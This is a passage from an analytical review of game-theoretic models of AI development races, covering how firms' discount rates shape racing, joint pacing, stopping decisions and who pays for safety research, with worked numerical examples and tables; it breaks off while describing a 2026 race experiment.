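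Patience can help firms cooperate in ways that make the world less safe. In a case with constant hazard and sufficiently patient firms, Fudenberg and Koh construct a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing at full speed. Each waits while the other leads, and each expects to earn more than it would from joint pacing. But this takes the frontier above the threshold, so everyone else bears a risk of disaster that pacing would have avoided.

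### Giving each firm its own discount rate

Fudenberg and Koh's paper uses a common discount rate r for both firms. Giving one firm r₁ and the other r₂ is an extension of their model, and the results that follow from it are not in the paper. All of these results use the linear-risk example.

The necessary condition still applies when discount rates differ, because each firm compares P(0) with R(0) using only its own rate. A firm with r above 6.5 can therefore secure more by racing than it would get from permanent joint pacing, and it breaks away from a tie even if the other firm is almost perfectly patient. Averaging the two rates would give the wrong answer. Two firms with r = 4.5 both prefer pacing, but with rates of 2 and 7, which have the same average, the less patient firm races.

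A temporary joint slowdown from a tie fails for the same reason. If the firms pace for a while and then race, each firm's value is a weighted average of P(0) and R(0). For the impatient firm, any such average is lower than R(0), which it can get by racing immediately.

The patient firm cannot repair this by slowing down alone. Suppose that it has r = 2 and its rival races whatever happens. From a tie, any slowdown puts the patient firm behind. The rival's capability then determines D, so the danger is exactly what it would have been if both had raced:

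| The patient firm's choice, starting level | Value to the patient firm | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.472 | That of a joint race |
| Pace at half speed | 0.345 | The same |
| Stop developing | 0.267 | The same |

If the patient firm slowed down alone, it would lose 27 percent of its value without reducing the risk. So it races too, even though it knows the race has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster within six and a half years and it cares a great deal about the years after that. An observer who saw only the firms' speeds could not tell which one was patient.

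When both firms switch from pacing to racing, the patient firm loses 29 percent of the value of its future profits, while the firm with r = 7 gains half of one percent. An even less patient firm would gain little more, since the advantage of racing is at most about 2 percent at any discount rate in this example. Because the impatient firm prefers racing only slightly, a side payment could persuade it to keep pacing. The prediction is also fragile, since a little concern for people outside the company, or a small loss of reputation from breaking away, would be enough to reverse the firm's preference.

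Rivals with different discount rates can still sustain joint pacing. Firms with r = 3 and r = 6 both prefer pacing, although the first gains 16 percent from it and the second only about 1 percent. Each would also keep racing, from any position, against a rival that never stops, so the grim trigger is credible even without a ceiling on the hazard. Lasting joint pacing is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Whether it is possible depends on the patience of the less patient firm, and making the other firm more patient does not help.

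### When one firm starts ahead

When the patient firm is ahead, its own progress determines the risk. Suppose it starts exactly at the threshold, with its rival slightly behind and racing. If the patient firm paces, the frontier stays at the threshold and there is no risk until the rival catches up.

This safe period can last longer than the lead took to build. The rival closes the gap at a speed of 1 − g, so with g = 1/2, a lead that took six months to build at full speed lasts through a year of pacing. Once the firms are level, the patient firm has to race too if the rival keeps racing. By then safety has advanced for another year, so the race starts with no excess danger and its risks arrive a year later.

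Whether a leader makes this choice depends on its own discount rate. The table below assumes that the rival always races and that the leader is ahead by 0.1, which is one year of full-speed work when the unit is ten years. Each figure is the leader's value divided by its current profit rate. Fudenberg and Koh give the two values for r = 3, and the other rows use the same formula.

| Leader's discount rate | Race at once | Pace until the rival catches up, then race |
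|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| 7 | 0.155 | 0.146 |

The patient leader gains 2 percent by slowing down, even though it gives up its lead and knows that a race will follow. With a lead five times as long, it gains 5 percent. An impatient leader would lose 6 percent by slowing down, so it races. When the impatient firm leads, its patient rival cannot affect the danger until it catches up, which it cannot do while the leader moves at full speed.

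With discount rates of 2 and 7, it matters which firm starts ahead. If the patient firm is ahead, the world gets a safe period proportional to the lead. If the firms are level or the impatient one is ahead, the race can begin immediately. This partly supports the argument, common among safety-minded developers, that a careful company should try to lead so that it can slow down later. But the slowdown ends when the rival catches up, and a patient firm that races above the threshold to build its lead creates the danger it hopes to reduce.

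The same restraint is far more valuable when the rival is also patient. If both firms have r = 2, the follower catches up and then paces too, which raises the leader's value from 0.481 to 0.612. Most of what a patient leader can gain from slowing down depends on what its rival does after catching up.

### Which equilibria the two-rate argument settles

The next table gives the results for firms that start level at the threshold. Its last column shows whether racing from every position, including when ahead, is a Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a stronger statement than "both firms race".

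| The two discount rates | Lasting joint pacing from a tie | Racing from every position |
|---|---|---|
| Both between 2.5 and 6.5 | Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| At least one below 2.5, neither above 6.5 | Nash equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| One above 6.5, the other above 2.5 | Impossible | Equilibrium |
| One above 6.5, the other below 2.5 | Impossible | Not an equilibrium |

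In the second row, joint pacing is a Nash equilibrium because breaking away would only start a race that neither firm wants. Subgame perfection also requires the threat of that race to be credible after every history, but a firm with r below 2.5 would not carry it out while ahead. If the two rates are equal, Fudenberg and Koh solve this with their other pacing strategies, in which a leader lets its rival catch up. Those strategies specify how far above the threshold two tied firms can be and still wait for safety. Firms with different discount rates may disagree about that distance, so the proof does not carry over directly.

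Neither of the paper's two equilibria holds in the last row, where r = 2 faces r = 7, because the impatient firm won't pace from a tie and the patient firm won't race when it is ahead. From a tie, racing forever is still each firm's best reply to a rival that does the same, so a permanent race is a Nash equilibrium. But if the impatient firm briefly held back, the patient firm would take the lead and then want to slow down. It is an open question whether the impatient firm could gain from this, and whether some pattern of alternating restraint could last.

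If both firms had r = 7, a theorem in the paper would rule out every such pattern. Under that theorem, every subgame-perfect equilibrium from a tie at the threshold is a permanent race when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount heavily enough. The proof adds the two firms' discounted profits and shows that no other path gives as high a total. This works only if both firms discount at the same rate, because firms with unequal rates could in principle trade profits across time, with the impatient one taking more now and the patient one more later. The two-rate argument therefore excludes lasting joint pacing between level firms when one has r above 6.5, but it does not prove that they must race at full speed forever.

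## Models in which patience makes little or no difference

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, one impatient firm is enough to rule out a lasting slowdown between level rivals. Discounting matters much less in other recent models of AI races, and sometimes the discount rate drops out of the result. This happens when the reward for going further and the danger it adds both affect the same future payoffs. Impatience then shrinks the reward and the danger in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is larger.

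### Racing when stopping ends the danger

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that decide only when to stop advancing their technology. Both advance at the same fixed speed, each sees immediately if the other stops, and neither can restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm is extending the frontier, there is a hazard λ of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, as if reaching some unknown level of technology would trigger it. Once the frontier stops moving, the danger is over, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built.

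Take a firm whose rival has already stopped. It earns π a year, and if it stops now, those profits are worth π/r. Suppose that it continues for a short time dt instead, during which its profits grow at the proportional rate g. It collects π dt along the way. With probability 1 − λ dt it survives to earn π(1 + g dt) a year from then on, and it discounts that income by a further r dt because of the wait. Adding these up and ignoring terms in dt² gives

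π/r + (π/r)(g − λ) dt

The wait costs the firm r dt × π/r, or π dt, which is what it earns while waiting. The two cancel, so r remains only in the factor π/r, which measures how much the firm has at stake. The firm continues while g is above λ and stops when g equals λ, however patient it is.

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year, and another month of development would raise its profits by 1 percent forever but carry a 0.8 percent risk of a disaster that ends them. At a discount rate of 5 percent, its future profits are worth 2,000, so continuing brings a gain of 20 and an expected loss of 16. At a rate of 50 percent, they are worth 200, and the gain of 2 still exceeds the expected loss of 1.6, so the firm continues development at either rate.

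Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with two active firms, the frontier ends up between a floor and a ceiling in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The ceiling is the technology level at which a firm tied with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to stay there. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The proof assumes a common discount rate, but each step compares only payoffs to the same firm, so the same bounds hold if the firms have different rates.

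Patience can still affect what happens between the bounds. In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a market share that depends on how far ahead it is. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows as the technology advances. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the equilibrium in which both firms know in advance who will stop first. The paper uses a discount rate of 0.1, and the table extends its results to other rates.

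| Market share with a one-unit lead | Discount rate of the first firm to stop | Technology at first stop | Technology at second stop | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | Any | 2.75 | 2.75 | 63% |
| 88% | 0.1 | 2.75 | 3.16 | 72% |
| 88% | 0.5 | 3.42 | 3.66 | 81% |

When a lead is worth less, both firms go to the ceiling whatever their discount rates. When it is worth more, the first firm stops early because its rival will then stop earlier too. Stopping a little later would raise the first firm's profits immediately, while the drawbacks, a more advanced rival and a longer period of danger, would come later. An impatient firm therefore stops later. Only the first firm's patience matters, because the second follows the rule g = λ.

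The discount rate cancels out largely because the model gives firms no choice of speed, which patience could otherwise affect, and no development costs. The discount rate also matters if firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, a case that belongs with the detection of violations.

The economist Chad Jones found a similar result for a single planner with no rival, in a talk summarised by Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series. The planner uses AI until the value of the lives at risk outweighs the gain in growth, and the stopping date does not depend on the discount rate. With basic parameters, the planner runs AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. The stopping date is highly sensitive to the planner's risk aversion.

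### Danger that remains after development stops

All the danger in *Racing to Ruin* is step hazard, which ends when development does. The result changes if there is also state hazard, which lasts as long as a dangerous system is in use, even if development has stopped. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), a world that kept repeating the past century, with its nuclear standoffs, would presumably suffer a catastrophe eventually.

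Suppose that the lone firm in *Racing to Ruin* still faces the hazard λ after it stops. Its profits are then worth π/(r + λ) rather than π/r. By continuing, it raises its profits at rate g, but it also raises the hazard that it will have to live with. If that hazard grows at rate k while the firm develops, and k is greater than g, the value of stopping peaks at

λ = g r / (k − g)

Now the discount rate matters a great deal. If profits grow by 10 percent a year and the hazard grows by 20 percent a year, the formula reduces to λ = r. A firm with a discount rate of 5 percent stops when the hazard reaches 5 percent a year, while a firm with a rate of 20 percent stops nearly seven years later, when the hazard reaches 20 percent. If stopping ended the danger, both firms would stop at 10 percent.

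This extension has no rival, and it assumes that safety research does not reduce the hazard after the firm stops. But it shows why *Racing to Ruin* and the pacing model give different results for patience. In the pacing model, a firm above the safety threshold remains in danger until safety catches up, so its choices today affect the risks it faces for years.

The better assumption for AI depends on the kind of disaster. Ending development removes most of the danger if the main concern is a new model escaping control during training or testing, but the danger remains if it comes from models already in use or from people who have obtained a copy.

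### A race driven mainly by the prize

Gan's model includes both kinds of danger as well as discounting, but competition for commercial leadership drives most of its results. It covers a "takeoff" period, from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Computing power doubles every six months. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that advances more slowly has more of it when it reaches each level of capability.

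A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps the value of its business, and one also wins a prize that makes up half of the labs' combined value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. Gan takes the speed and danger of an all-out race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

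| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with the prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share the labs would jointly choose to maximise their total value. That total excludes everyone else's losses, so even this slow pace is not socially optimal.

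To explain the gap, Gan calculates V, the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. At the racing speed V is 8.3 percent a month. That is not 8.3 percentage points off the chance of catastrophe, since a month's delay by all the labs would lower it from 75 to about 73 percent. A single lab produces only one Nth of the hazard, where N is the number of labs, so it sees a benefit of V/N from its own delay. Against that, it loses r through discounting and also some of its odds of winning. In equilibrium the two sides balance, which gives

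V = N r + κ (N − 1) w

Here w, the prize's share of the labs' combined value, is 0.5, and κ measures how much an early arrival helps. Gan's value for κ is 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three labs and r = 0.25 percent a month, discounting accounts for 0.25 of the 8.3 points. The hazard externality (each lab ignores the share of the danger that its rivals bear) accounts for 0.50, and the contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5.

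How much of the added risk comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Replacing the contest with a lottery, while keeping the externality, closes 91 percent of the gap between the racing risk and the common-rule risk. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which triples the weight of every private gain from speed, including the prize, relative to that danger.

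### How impatient the labs would have to be

Gan chose κ to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the contest gets the credit for whatever discounting and the externality leave unexplained. How much they leave depends on the discount rate, which is an assumption. V at a given research share depends only on the technology, so it is easy to redo the split for other rates:

| Discount rate per year | Discounting and externality (N r), per month | Left for the contest, per month |
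|---|---|---|
| 3% (Gan's assumption) | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 5.75% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 3.25% |
| 33% | 8.25% | 0 |

So labs with a discount rate of about 2.75 percent a month, or 33 percent a year, would race this fast even if there were no prize for coming first. That implies a planning horizon of three years, short but not absurd for a young company that might run out of money. The required rate is much lower if AI is less dangerous. In another case Gan works through, an all-out race carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, V is 1.7 percent a month, and a discount rate of roughly 7 percent a year is enough. An investor in an ordinary listed company might require a higher return than that. Gan's claim that discounting and the externality cannot explain the race therefore holds only if labs are patient, and it is strongest when the danger is high.

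With Gan's value of κ held fixed, patience has only a modest effect on the speed of the race. Perfectly patient labs would still face the 7.5 points from the contest, and interpolating between Gan's results puts their takeoff at about 20 months rather than 18. Doubling every lab's discount rate to 6 percent a year would shorten the time to takeoff to just under 16 months.

Making only one lab less patient changes even less. Suppose one of the three labs has a discount rate of 20 percent a year and the others stay at 3 percent. Under Gan's condition for a single lab, the impatient lab puts 95 percent of its computing power into research, the most it can, and finishes takeoff in 14.6 months. Its chance of winning the prize rises from 33 to 39 percent. The other two barely respond, because at Gan's values a small change in the odds hardly affects their incentive to hurry. The chance of catastrophe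 rises from 75 to 77 percent. It could not go much higher whatever this lab's discount rate, because the lab is already at its maximum speed and runs only one of the three frontiers.

Whether the prize is a fixed sum or a lasting income makes no difference in Gan's model, unlike in the patent races. Firms in a patent race spend money to go faster, so a smaller prize justifies less spending. Labs in Gan's model go faster by accepting more danger to the prize itself, so valuing the prize less reduces the expected loss from speed as much as the benefit. The only remaining effect of impatience is a dislike of waiting, which always makes the impatient lab faster.

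Patience has a far larger effect on the pace that labs would want if a rule bound them all. Under such a rule nobody gets ahead, so the contest drops out, and each lab prefers the pace at which V equals its own discount rate. Gan's results for other cases happen to give several points on that curve:

| A lab's discount rate per year | Length of takeoff it would choose for all | Chance of catastrophe |
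|---|---|---|
| 3% | 69 months | 6% |
| 9% | 55 months | 12% |
| 33% | 37 months | 33% |
| 60% | 28 months | 53% |

Labs that race at nearly the same speed could therefore disagree by years about how slow an agreement should be.

These figures come from a hypothetical scenario, not measured behaviour. Each lab's safety effort is fixed, and it picks one research share for the whole takeoff, so it cannot react when a rival pulls ahead. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during takeoff. An impatient lab would presumably care more about that revenue, and serving customers takes computing power away from research, so including it might weaken the link between impatience and speed.

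### When a catastrophe would cost both sides the same

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the broadest claim that patience is irrelevant. Two states can each deploy AGI, at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability p, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, it is worth V, of which the state that did not deploy gets a share S. If it is unsafe, both states lose D. The payoffs are:

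- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same for the leader and the follower. A state choosing between the two roles can therefore ignore it, and leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p). With invented values of p = 0.5, I = 10, D = 100 and S = 0, so that the follower gets nothing, that threshold is 20. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If V is 60, the leader expects −30 and the follower −50, so each state would rather lead at an expected loss than let the other lead. Raising D to 1,000 moves the top of the region to 1,020 and leaves the bottom at 20.

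Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state avoids war by not striking, so the harm from war counts only against striking and deters a first strike. A penalty that falls only on the deploying state would have a similar effect, as would sharing the prize. If the prize is split equally, leading is never better than following.

According to Tan, the cancellation holds "regardless of players' discount rates or patience levels". This is correct for the two payoffs above. A state that expects its rival to deploy tomorrow would rather deploy today, and a rival that foresees this would rather move earlier still. Each step compares payoffs only a moment apart, so discounting has almost no effect. But Tan derives the thresholds from a static comparison and leaves the best date for deployment to future research, so the claim does not establish who deploys first or when.

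Unequal discount rates can determine which state deploys first and when, if V is the value of a lasting income. An income of v a year is worth v/r, while the cost I is due at once. In the example, a state with a 5 percent rate needs an income of 1 a year for V to reach 20, while a state with a 20 percent rate needs 4 a year. If the income on offer grows by 20 percent a year, the patient state wants to lead about seven years before its rival does. Deploying that early would still bring an expected loss, so it does better to wait until just before its rival would move. The patient state therefore deploys first, on a date that depends on the impatient state's discount rate. This order agrees with Nishihara's model of market entry, which does solve for timing with two discount rates.

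Unequal patience also matters if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. The loss from catastrophe then no longer cancels out. It leaves D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If D stands for the loss of a future income, a state with a 5 percent discount rate values it four times as highly as one with a 20 percent rate, say at 400 rather than 100. If each state believes its own AI is five percentage points safer, the impatient state's threshold falls from 20 to 10. The patient state's threshold falls below zero, so it would deploy an AI of no economic value just to keep its rival from going first. If a state believes its rival's AI is safer, patience raises its threshold instead.

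Patience matters again if the states can make a binding agreement to wait. If V is 150 in the original example, deploying now is worth 15 to a state that is sure of going first. If a five-year delay would raise the chance of a safe system to 90 percent and give both states even odds of leading, each could expect 52.5 in five years. That is worth 41 today at a discount rate of 5 percent and 4 at a rate of 50 percent, so the patient state accepts the delay and the impatient one refuses. But inside the suicide region, both would accept at any discount rate, because deploying now means an expected loss.

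Tan's pessimism about restraint depends on assuming that the race is already under way and the rival is about to deploy. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice before a race begins, find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan's model also gives both states the same D, but the expected loss would cancel even if D differed, because each state's own loss appears in both of the payoffs it compares. The loss fails to cancel only if it depends on who deploys, as when a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's.

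### Timing and the return of patience

Patience cancels out of these models because the benefits and costs of speed arrive at the same time. In AI development they often arrive at different times, and patience then matters. For example, when the danger outlasts development, the profits start at once but the risk continues for years, which leads impatient developers to take more risk.

Spending on research, by contrast, makes patience matter. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, another month of development was worth a net 4 to the patient firm and 0.4 to the impatient one. If the month also costs 1 in salaries and computing power, the patient firm continues and the impatient firm stops. In general, a firm with research costs of c a year continues only while g − λ is greater than rc/π, so higher costs or a higher discount rate make it stop sooner. The same is true of a penalty due as soon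 as a disaster happens, such as a forfeited deposit.

Both effects apply to a developer that spends heavily on research and whose models remain dangerous after release. Its impatience could then lead it to stop earlier or later than a patient rival, depending on whether the research costs or the lasting danger has the larger effect.

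## Whether the more patient side invests more in safety

A more patient developer should be more willing to pay for safety research, because the spending comes now and the danger it reduces comes later. We can't test this with the race models described so far. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed that neither firm pays for, and in Gan's model each lab's safety effort is fixed. When developers can choose how much to spend, the more patient one may end up paying for all the safety research. But it may also have reasons to wait, or to spend the money on faster development instead.

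### Safety research as a shared good

Much safety research helps companies that did not pay for it. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in one company's model can often be used on another's, and if a disaster would harm everyone, each company also gains when its rival's model is safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with high upfront costs, probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied. It suggests that governments could require AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual insurer that they would own together. The companies would then, in effect, share the cost of safety research.

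Some safety work pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little because it does not capture the full benefit.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses asteroid defence to show that countries face the same problem. The United States and Europe appear to pay for nearly all of it, though an impact could happen anywhere. Even American spending is low. By Chevalier's rough estimate, it implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the comparable benchmark from US safety policy. Chevalier expects free-riding on AI alignment research too, and warns that countries with a greater need for immediate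 economic benefits might add to the risk if others held back.

### Who pays when both sides could

A small invented game shows how patience affects the bill. Two firms each expect an income of $10 billion a year from AI, starting in five years and lasting forever. On the day it starts, there is a one-off 20 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy both incomes. Each $1 billion of safety research done now halves that risk, whoever pays for it. If total spending is X billion dollars, the risk is

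q(X) = 0.2 × 2^(−X)

What firm i has at stake is the value today of the income it could lose:

B_i = e^(−5r_i) × 10/r_i

That comes to $156 billion for a firm with a 5 percent discount rate and $18 billion for one with a 20 percent rate. Another dollar of research lowers the risk by −q′(X), so firm i will pay for it as long as −q′(X) B_i is at least 1. The patient firm wants spending to continue until the total reaches $4.43 billion, and the impatient firm until it reaches $1.35 billion.

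Both firms benefit from total spending on safety research, regardless of who pays for it. If the patient firm spends $4.43 billion, another dollar of research is worth only 12 cents to the impatient firm, which therefore spends nothing. If the impatient firm instead spent its $1.35 billion, the patient firm would add only enough to reach the same $4.43 billion total, so the impatient firm would have done better to spend nothing. In the only equilibrium, the patient firm pays for all the research.

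| Discount rates | Total spending | Risk of disaster | Risk if the firms maximised their joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | $4.43 billion | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 5% and 20% | $4.43 billion | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 20% and 20% | $1.35 billion | 7.8% | 3.9% |

Free-riding does less damage between unequal firms than between equal ones. The patient firm holds 89 percent of the combined stake, so it already takes most of the joint loss into account when it decides alone. (The stakes of everyone outside the two firms are missing from all three rows.)

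The impatient firm would pay for the safety research instead if its AI income were more than 8.5 times its rival's. It would also contribute if the patient firm were short of money. If the patient firm could spend only $1 billion, the impatient firm would add $0.35 billion. If a donor then gave the patient firm another $0.2 billion for safety, total safety spending would not change, because the impatient firm would cut its own spending by the same amount. Both firms would also contribute if each additional unit of research cost a firm more than the last. If that additional cost rose linearly, they would contribute in proportion to their stakes, and the patient firm would do 89 percent of the research.

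Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a similar condition for a whole society, which should raise spending until the consumption it gives up is worth as much as the lives it can expect to save. In the baseline case, AI carries a 1 percent extinction risk ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. With a discount rate of about 1 percent, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for those ten years, even if future generations are given no weight.

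With the value of life after the danger unchanged, Jones's equation gives safety spending of 11.5 percent of GDP at a discount rate of 5 percent, and zero at rates above about 15 percent. A government with a discount rate of 20 percent would therefore spend nothing on safety even if it had nobody to free-ride on.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that delay matters in this way. In a public-goods experiment with delayed benefits, Kölle and Lauer (2018, *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*) found that impatience helped explain how contributions changed. The implied discount rates were around 50 percent.

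### When the patient side can wait

The more patient side may be willing to spend the most on safety without being the first to spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models funders who each have a fixed budget for the same public good and choose when to spend it. Unspent money earns a return. The funders care about total spending at each date, regardless of who contributes it.

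Equally patient funders behave much like a single funder, but Trammell proves that even a slight difference in patience changes this. In the simplest settings, the less patient funders pay for everything early on and the more patient ones pay for everything later. The patient funders' money does more good if they wait, because the early years are already well funded.

How long it waits can be worked out for a simple version of the model, in which every doubling of spending adds the same benefit and both funders commit to their plans at the start. If the impatient funder has a budget K_I and a discount rate r_I, and the patient one has K_P and r_P, the patient funder takes over after

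t* = (1/r_I) ln(1 + r_I K_I / (r_P K_P))

years. With equal budgets and rates of 5 and 20 percent, that is eight years. If the patient funder has only a tenth as much money as the impatient one, it waits nearly 19 years.

The impatient funder can exploit this by spending quickly, knowing that its patient partner will cover the later years. Trammell calls this a "first-mover advantage". A small patient funder still benefits greatly from waiting. Its payoff, relative to what it would get if it had to use a higher discount rate, typically grows without limit as its share of the money shrinks towards zero. Trammell's earlier paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), finds that a patient funder often does best to invest until it is rich enough to subsidise other people's spending.

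This only partly carries over to AI safety. Trammell's public good is useful at every date, whereas safety research is useless if it arrives after a disaster. If spending in the example above does good only during the next five years, the patient funder takes over after about two years and two months instead of eight years. The deadline also matters in Jones's results, where the best policy is to spend 10.2 percent of GDP a year if the danger is twenty years away and 16.9 percent if it is five years away.

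A company also differs from a foundation with a fixed budget because it can use the money for something else in the meantime. Postponing a cost by a year therefore saves the company a share r_i of that cost in today's terms, where r_i is its discount rate. Suppose that research loses a share g of its value each year it is delayed, because later work cannot build on it in time. After a wait of t years, a given amount of safety costs e^((g − r_i)t) times as much, in today's terms, as it would now. A company should start at once if g is above its discount rate and otherwise wait until the last moment. If g is 10 percent, a company with a 5 percent discount rate starts immediately and one with a 20 percent rate waits, which is the reverse of Trammell's order.

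People disagree about the sign of g for AI. It could be negative if researchers learn much more from later models, as Amodei's argument about 2023 implies, and then both firms would wait. But the essay *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* cites its writer's modelling, which suggests that funders of work on AI risk should be spending faster.

Some safety projects, such as a system for verifying an international agreement, are useful only once finished. Bhattacharya, Tokovenko and Sardana (2017), in *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good*, analysed contributions to such a project, but Zhang and Zou (2025), in *Corrigendum*, found an error in the solution and reversed two of the paper's main results. In the corrected solution, when the gap in patience is large enough, it is the patient contributors who cut back as the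 project nears completion. A larger gap also means the project is finished earlier, rather than later.

### When safety competes with speed

In the contribution game, each firm's income is secure unless disaster strikes. In a race, a firm could also spend its money on getting ahead. A patient firm values a lasting prize more, so it has a stronger reason to spend on speed as well as on safety. Whether a more patient firm favours speed or safety depends on when the danger comes.

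Suppose a firm has a 50 percent chance of winning an income that starts at once and lasts forever, unless a disaster ends it in ten years, which has a 20 percent chance of happening. The firm can spend its remaining money either on speed, which raises its chance of winning to 52 percent, or on safety, which cuts the risk of disaster to 10 percent. Speed raises the firm's expected value by 4 percent whatever its discount rate. Safety raises it by 6.9 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent, but by only 1.4 percent at a rate of 20 percent. So a patient firm buys safety, while an impatient one buys speed. If the disaster would strike on the first day instead, safety would add 12.5 percent at either rate, and patience would not affect the choice.

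A rival may also respond to better safety by going faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, the racing labs raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 66 percent. If each lab must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the labs again increase capability research, this time to 75 percent, and the risk is 54 percent. Each of Gan's labs does its own safety work, but a patient developer that gave its safety research away could expect a similar reaction, which would offset part of the reduction in risk.

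### When people expect extinction

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a developer that takes the danger more seriously may spend less on preventing it, because people who expect extinction have less reason to invest in the future.

In their model, a person faces a risk m of dying in each period and a separate risk M that humanity goes extinct. The person survives a period with probability (1 − M)(1 − m), so a selfish person who has no other reason to discount uses this number as the discount factor. For people who care about their descendants as much as themselves, the discount factor is 1 − M if births replace deaths, because the family then carries on whoever dies. Extinction risk makes everyone less patient, however altruistic they are, because having children doesn't protect a family line against it. The discount factor depends on the risk people believe they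 face, whether or not they are right.

Growiec and Prettner give no numerical example, but they cite two typical discount rates: about 33 percent a year for individuals in experiments and about 5 percent in models of whole economies. If both kinds of actor come to expect a 5 percent chance of extinction every year, the rates rise to roughly 38 and 10 percent. A permanent income then loses 13 percent of its value to the individual and half its value to the actor with the lower rate. Pessimism therefore reduces the value of future income more for patient actors, and rivals who share it differ less in how much they value that income.

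Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens people's incentive to spend money on preventing it. They allow one exception, which is that people may still support a measure if they believe it will lower the risk. This exception covers a lot of ground, since hardly anyone would pay for safety research that they expected to fail. But even when people trust the research, pessimism can raise or lower what they will pay, depending on what the research achieves. An income of 100 a year is worth 100/(r + M) to someone who expects extinction at rate M, which gives these values for a permanent reduction in M:

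| Believed risk per year | Cut by one point, r = 5% | Cut by a tenth, r = 5% | Cut by one point, r = 20% | Cut by a tenth, r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 333 | 28 | 24 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 111 | 53 | 17 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 48 | 48 | 11 | 11 |
| 20% | 17 | 35 | 6.4 | 13 |

The paradox holds everywhere in the table if a project removes a fixed amount of risk. If it removes a fixed share instead, pessimism raises what people will pay until the risk they believe in is about as high as their discount rate, and lowers it after that. A fixed share seems the more natural assumption for most safety research, since a method that catches one flaw in ten prevents more disasters when there are more to prevent. Under that assumption, the paradox applies mainly to patient people who are very pessimistic.

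If only one rival is pessimistic, the result depends on which one it is and whether it thinks the danger is preventable. Suppose the patient firm in the contribution game comes to expect an extra 20 percent annual risk of extinction that safety research cannot reduce. Its effective discount rate rises to 25 percent, and its stake falls from $156 billion to $11 billion, below its rival's. The patient firm now pays nothing and the impatient one pays $1.35 billion, so the risk that research can reduce rises from 0.9 percent to 7.8 percent. If the impatient firm held this belief instead, nothing would change, because it was already paying nothing.

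Believing that the preventable danger is greater has the opposite effect. If the patient firm doubles its estimate of that risk from 20 to 40 percent, it spends $1 billion more. The impatient firm would contribute nothing even if it were certain that disaster would strike without safety research, because it would then want total spending of $3.67 billion, and its rival already spends more than that.

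### Race experiments with people and language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested how players in an AI race choose between speed and safety. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of online participants played as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

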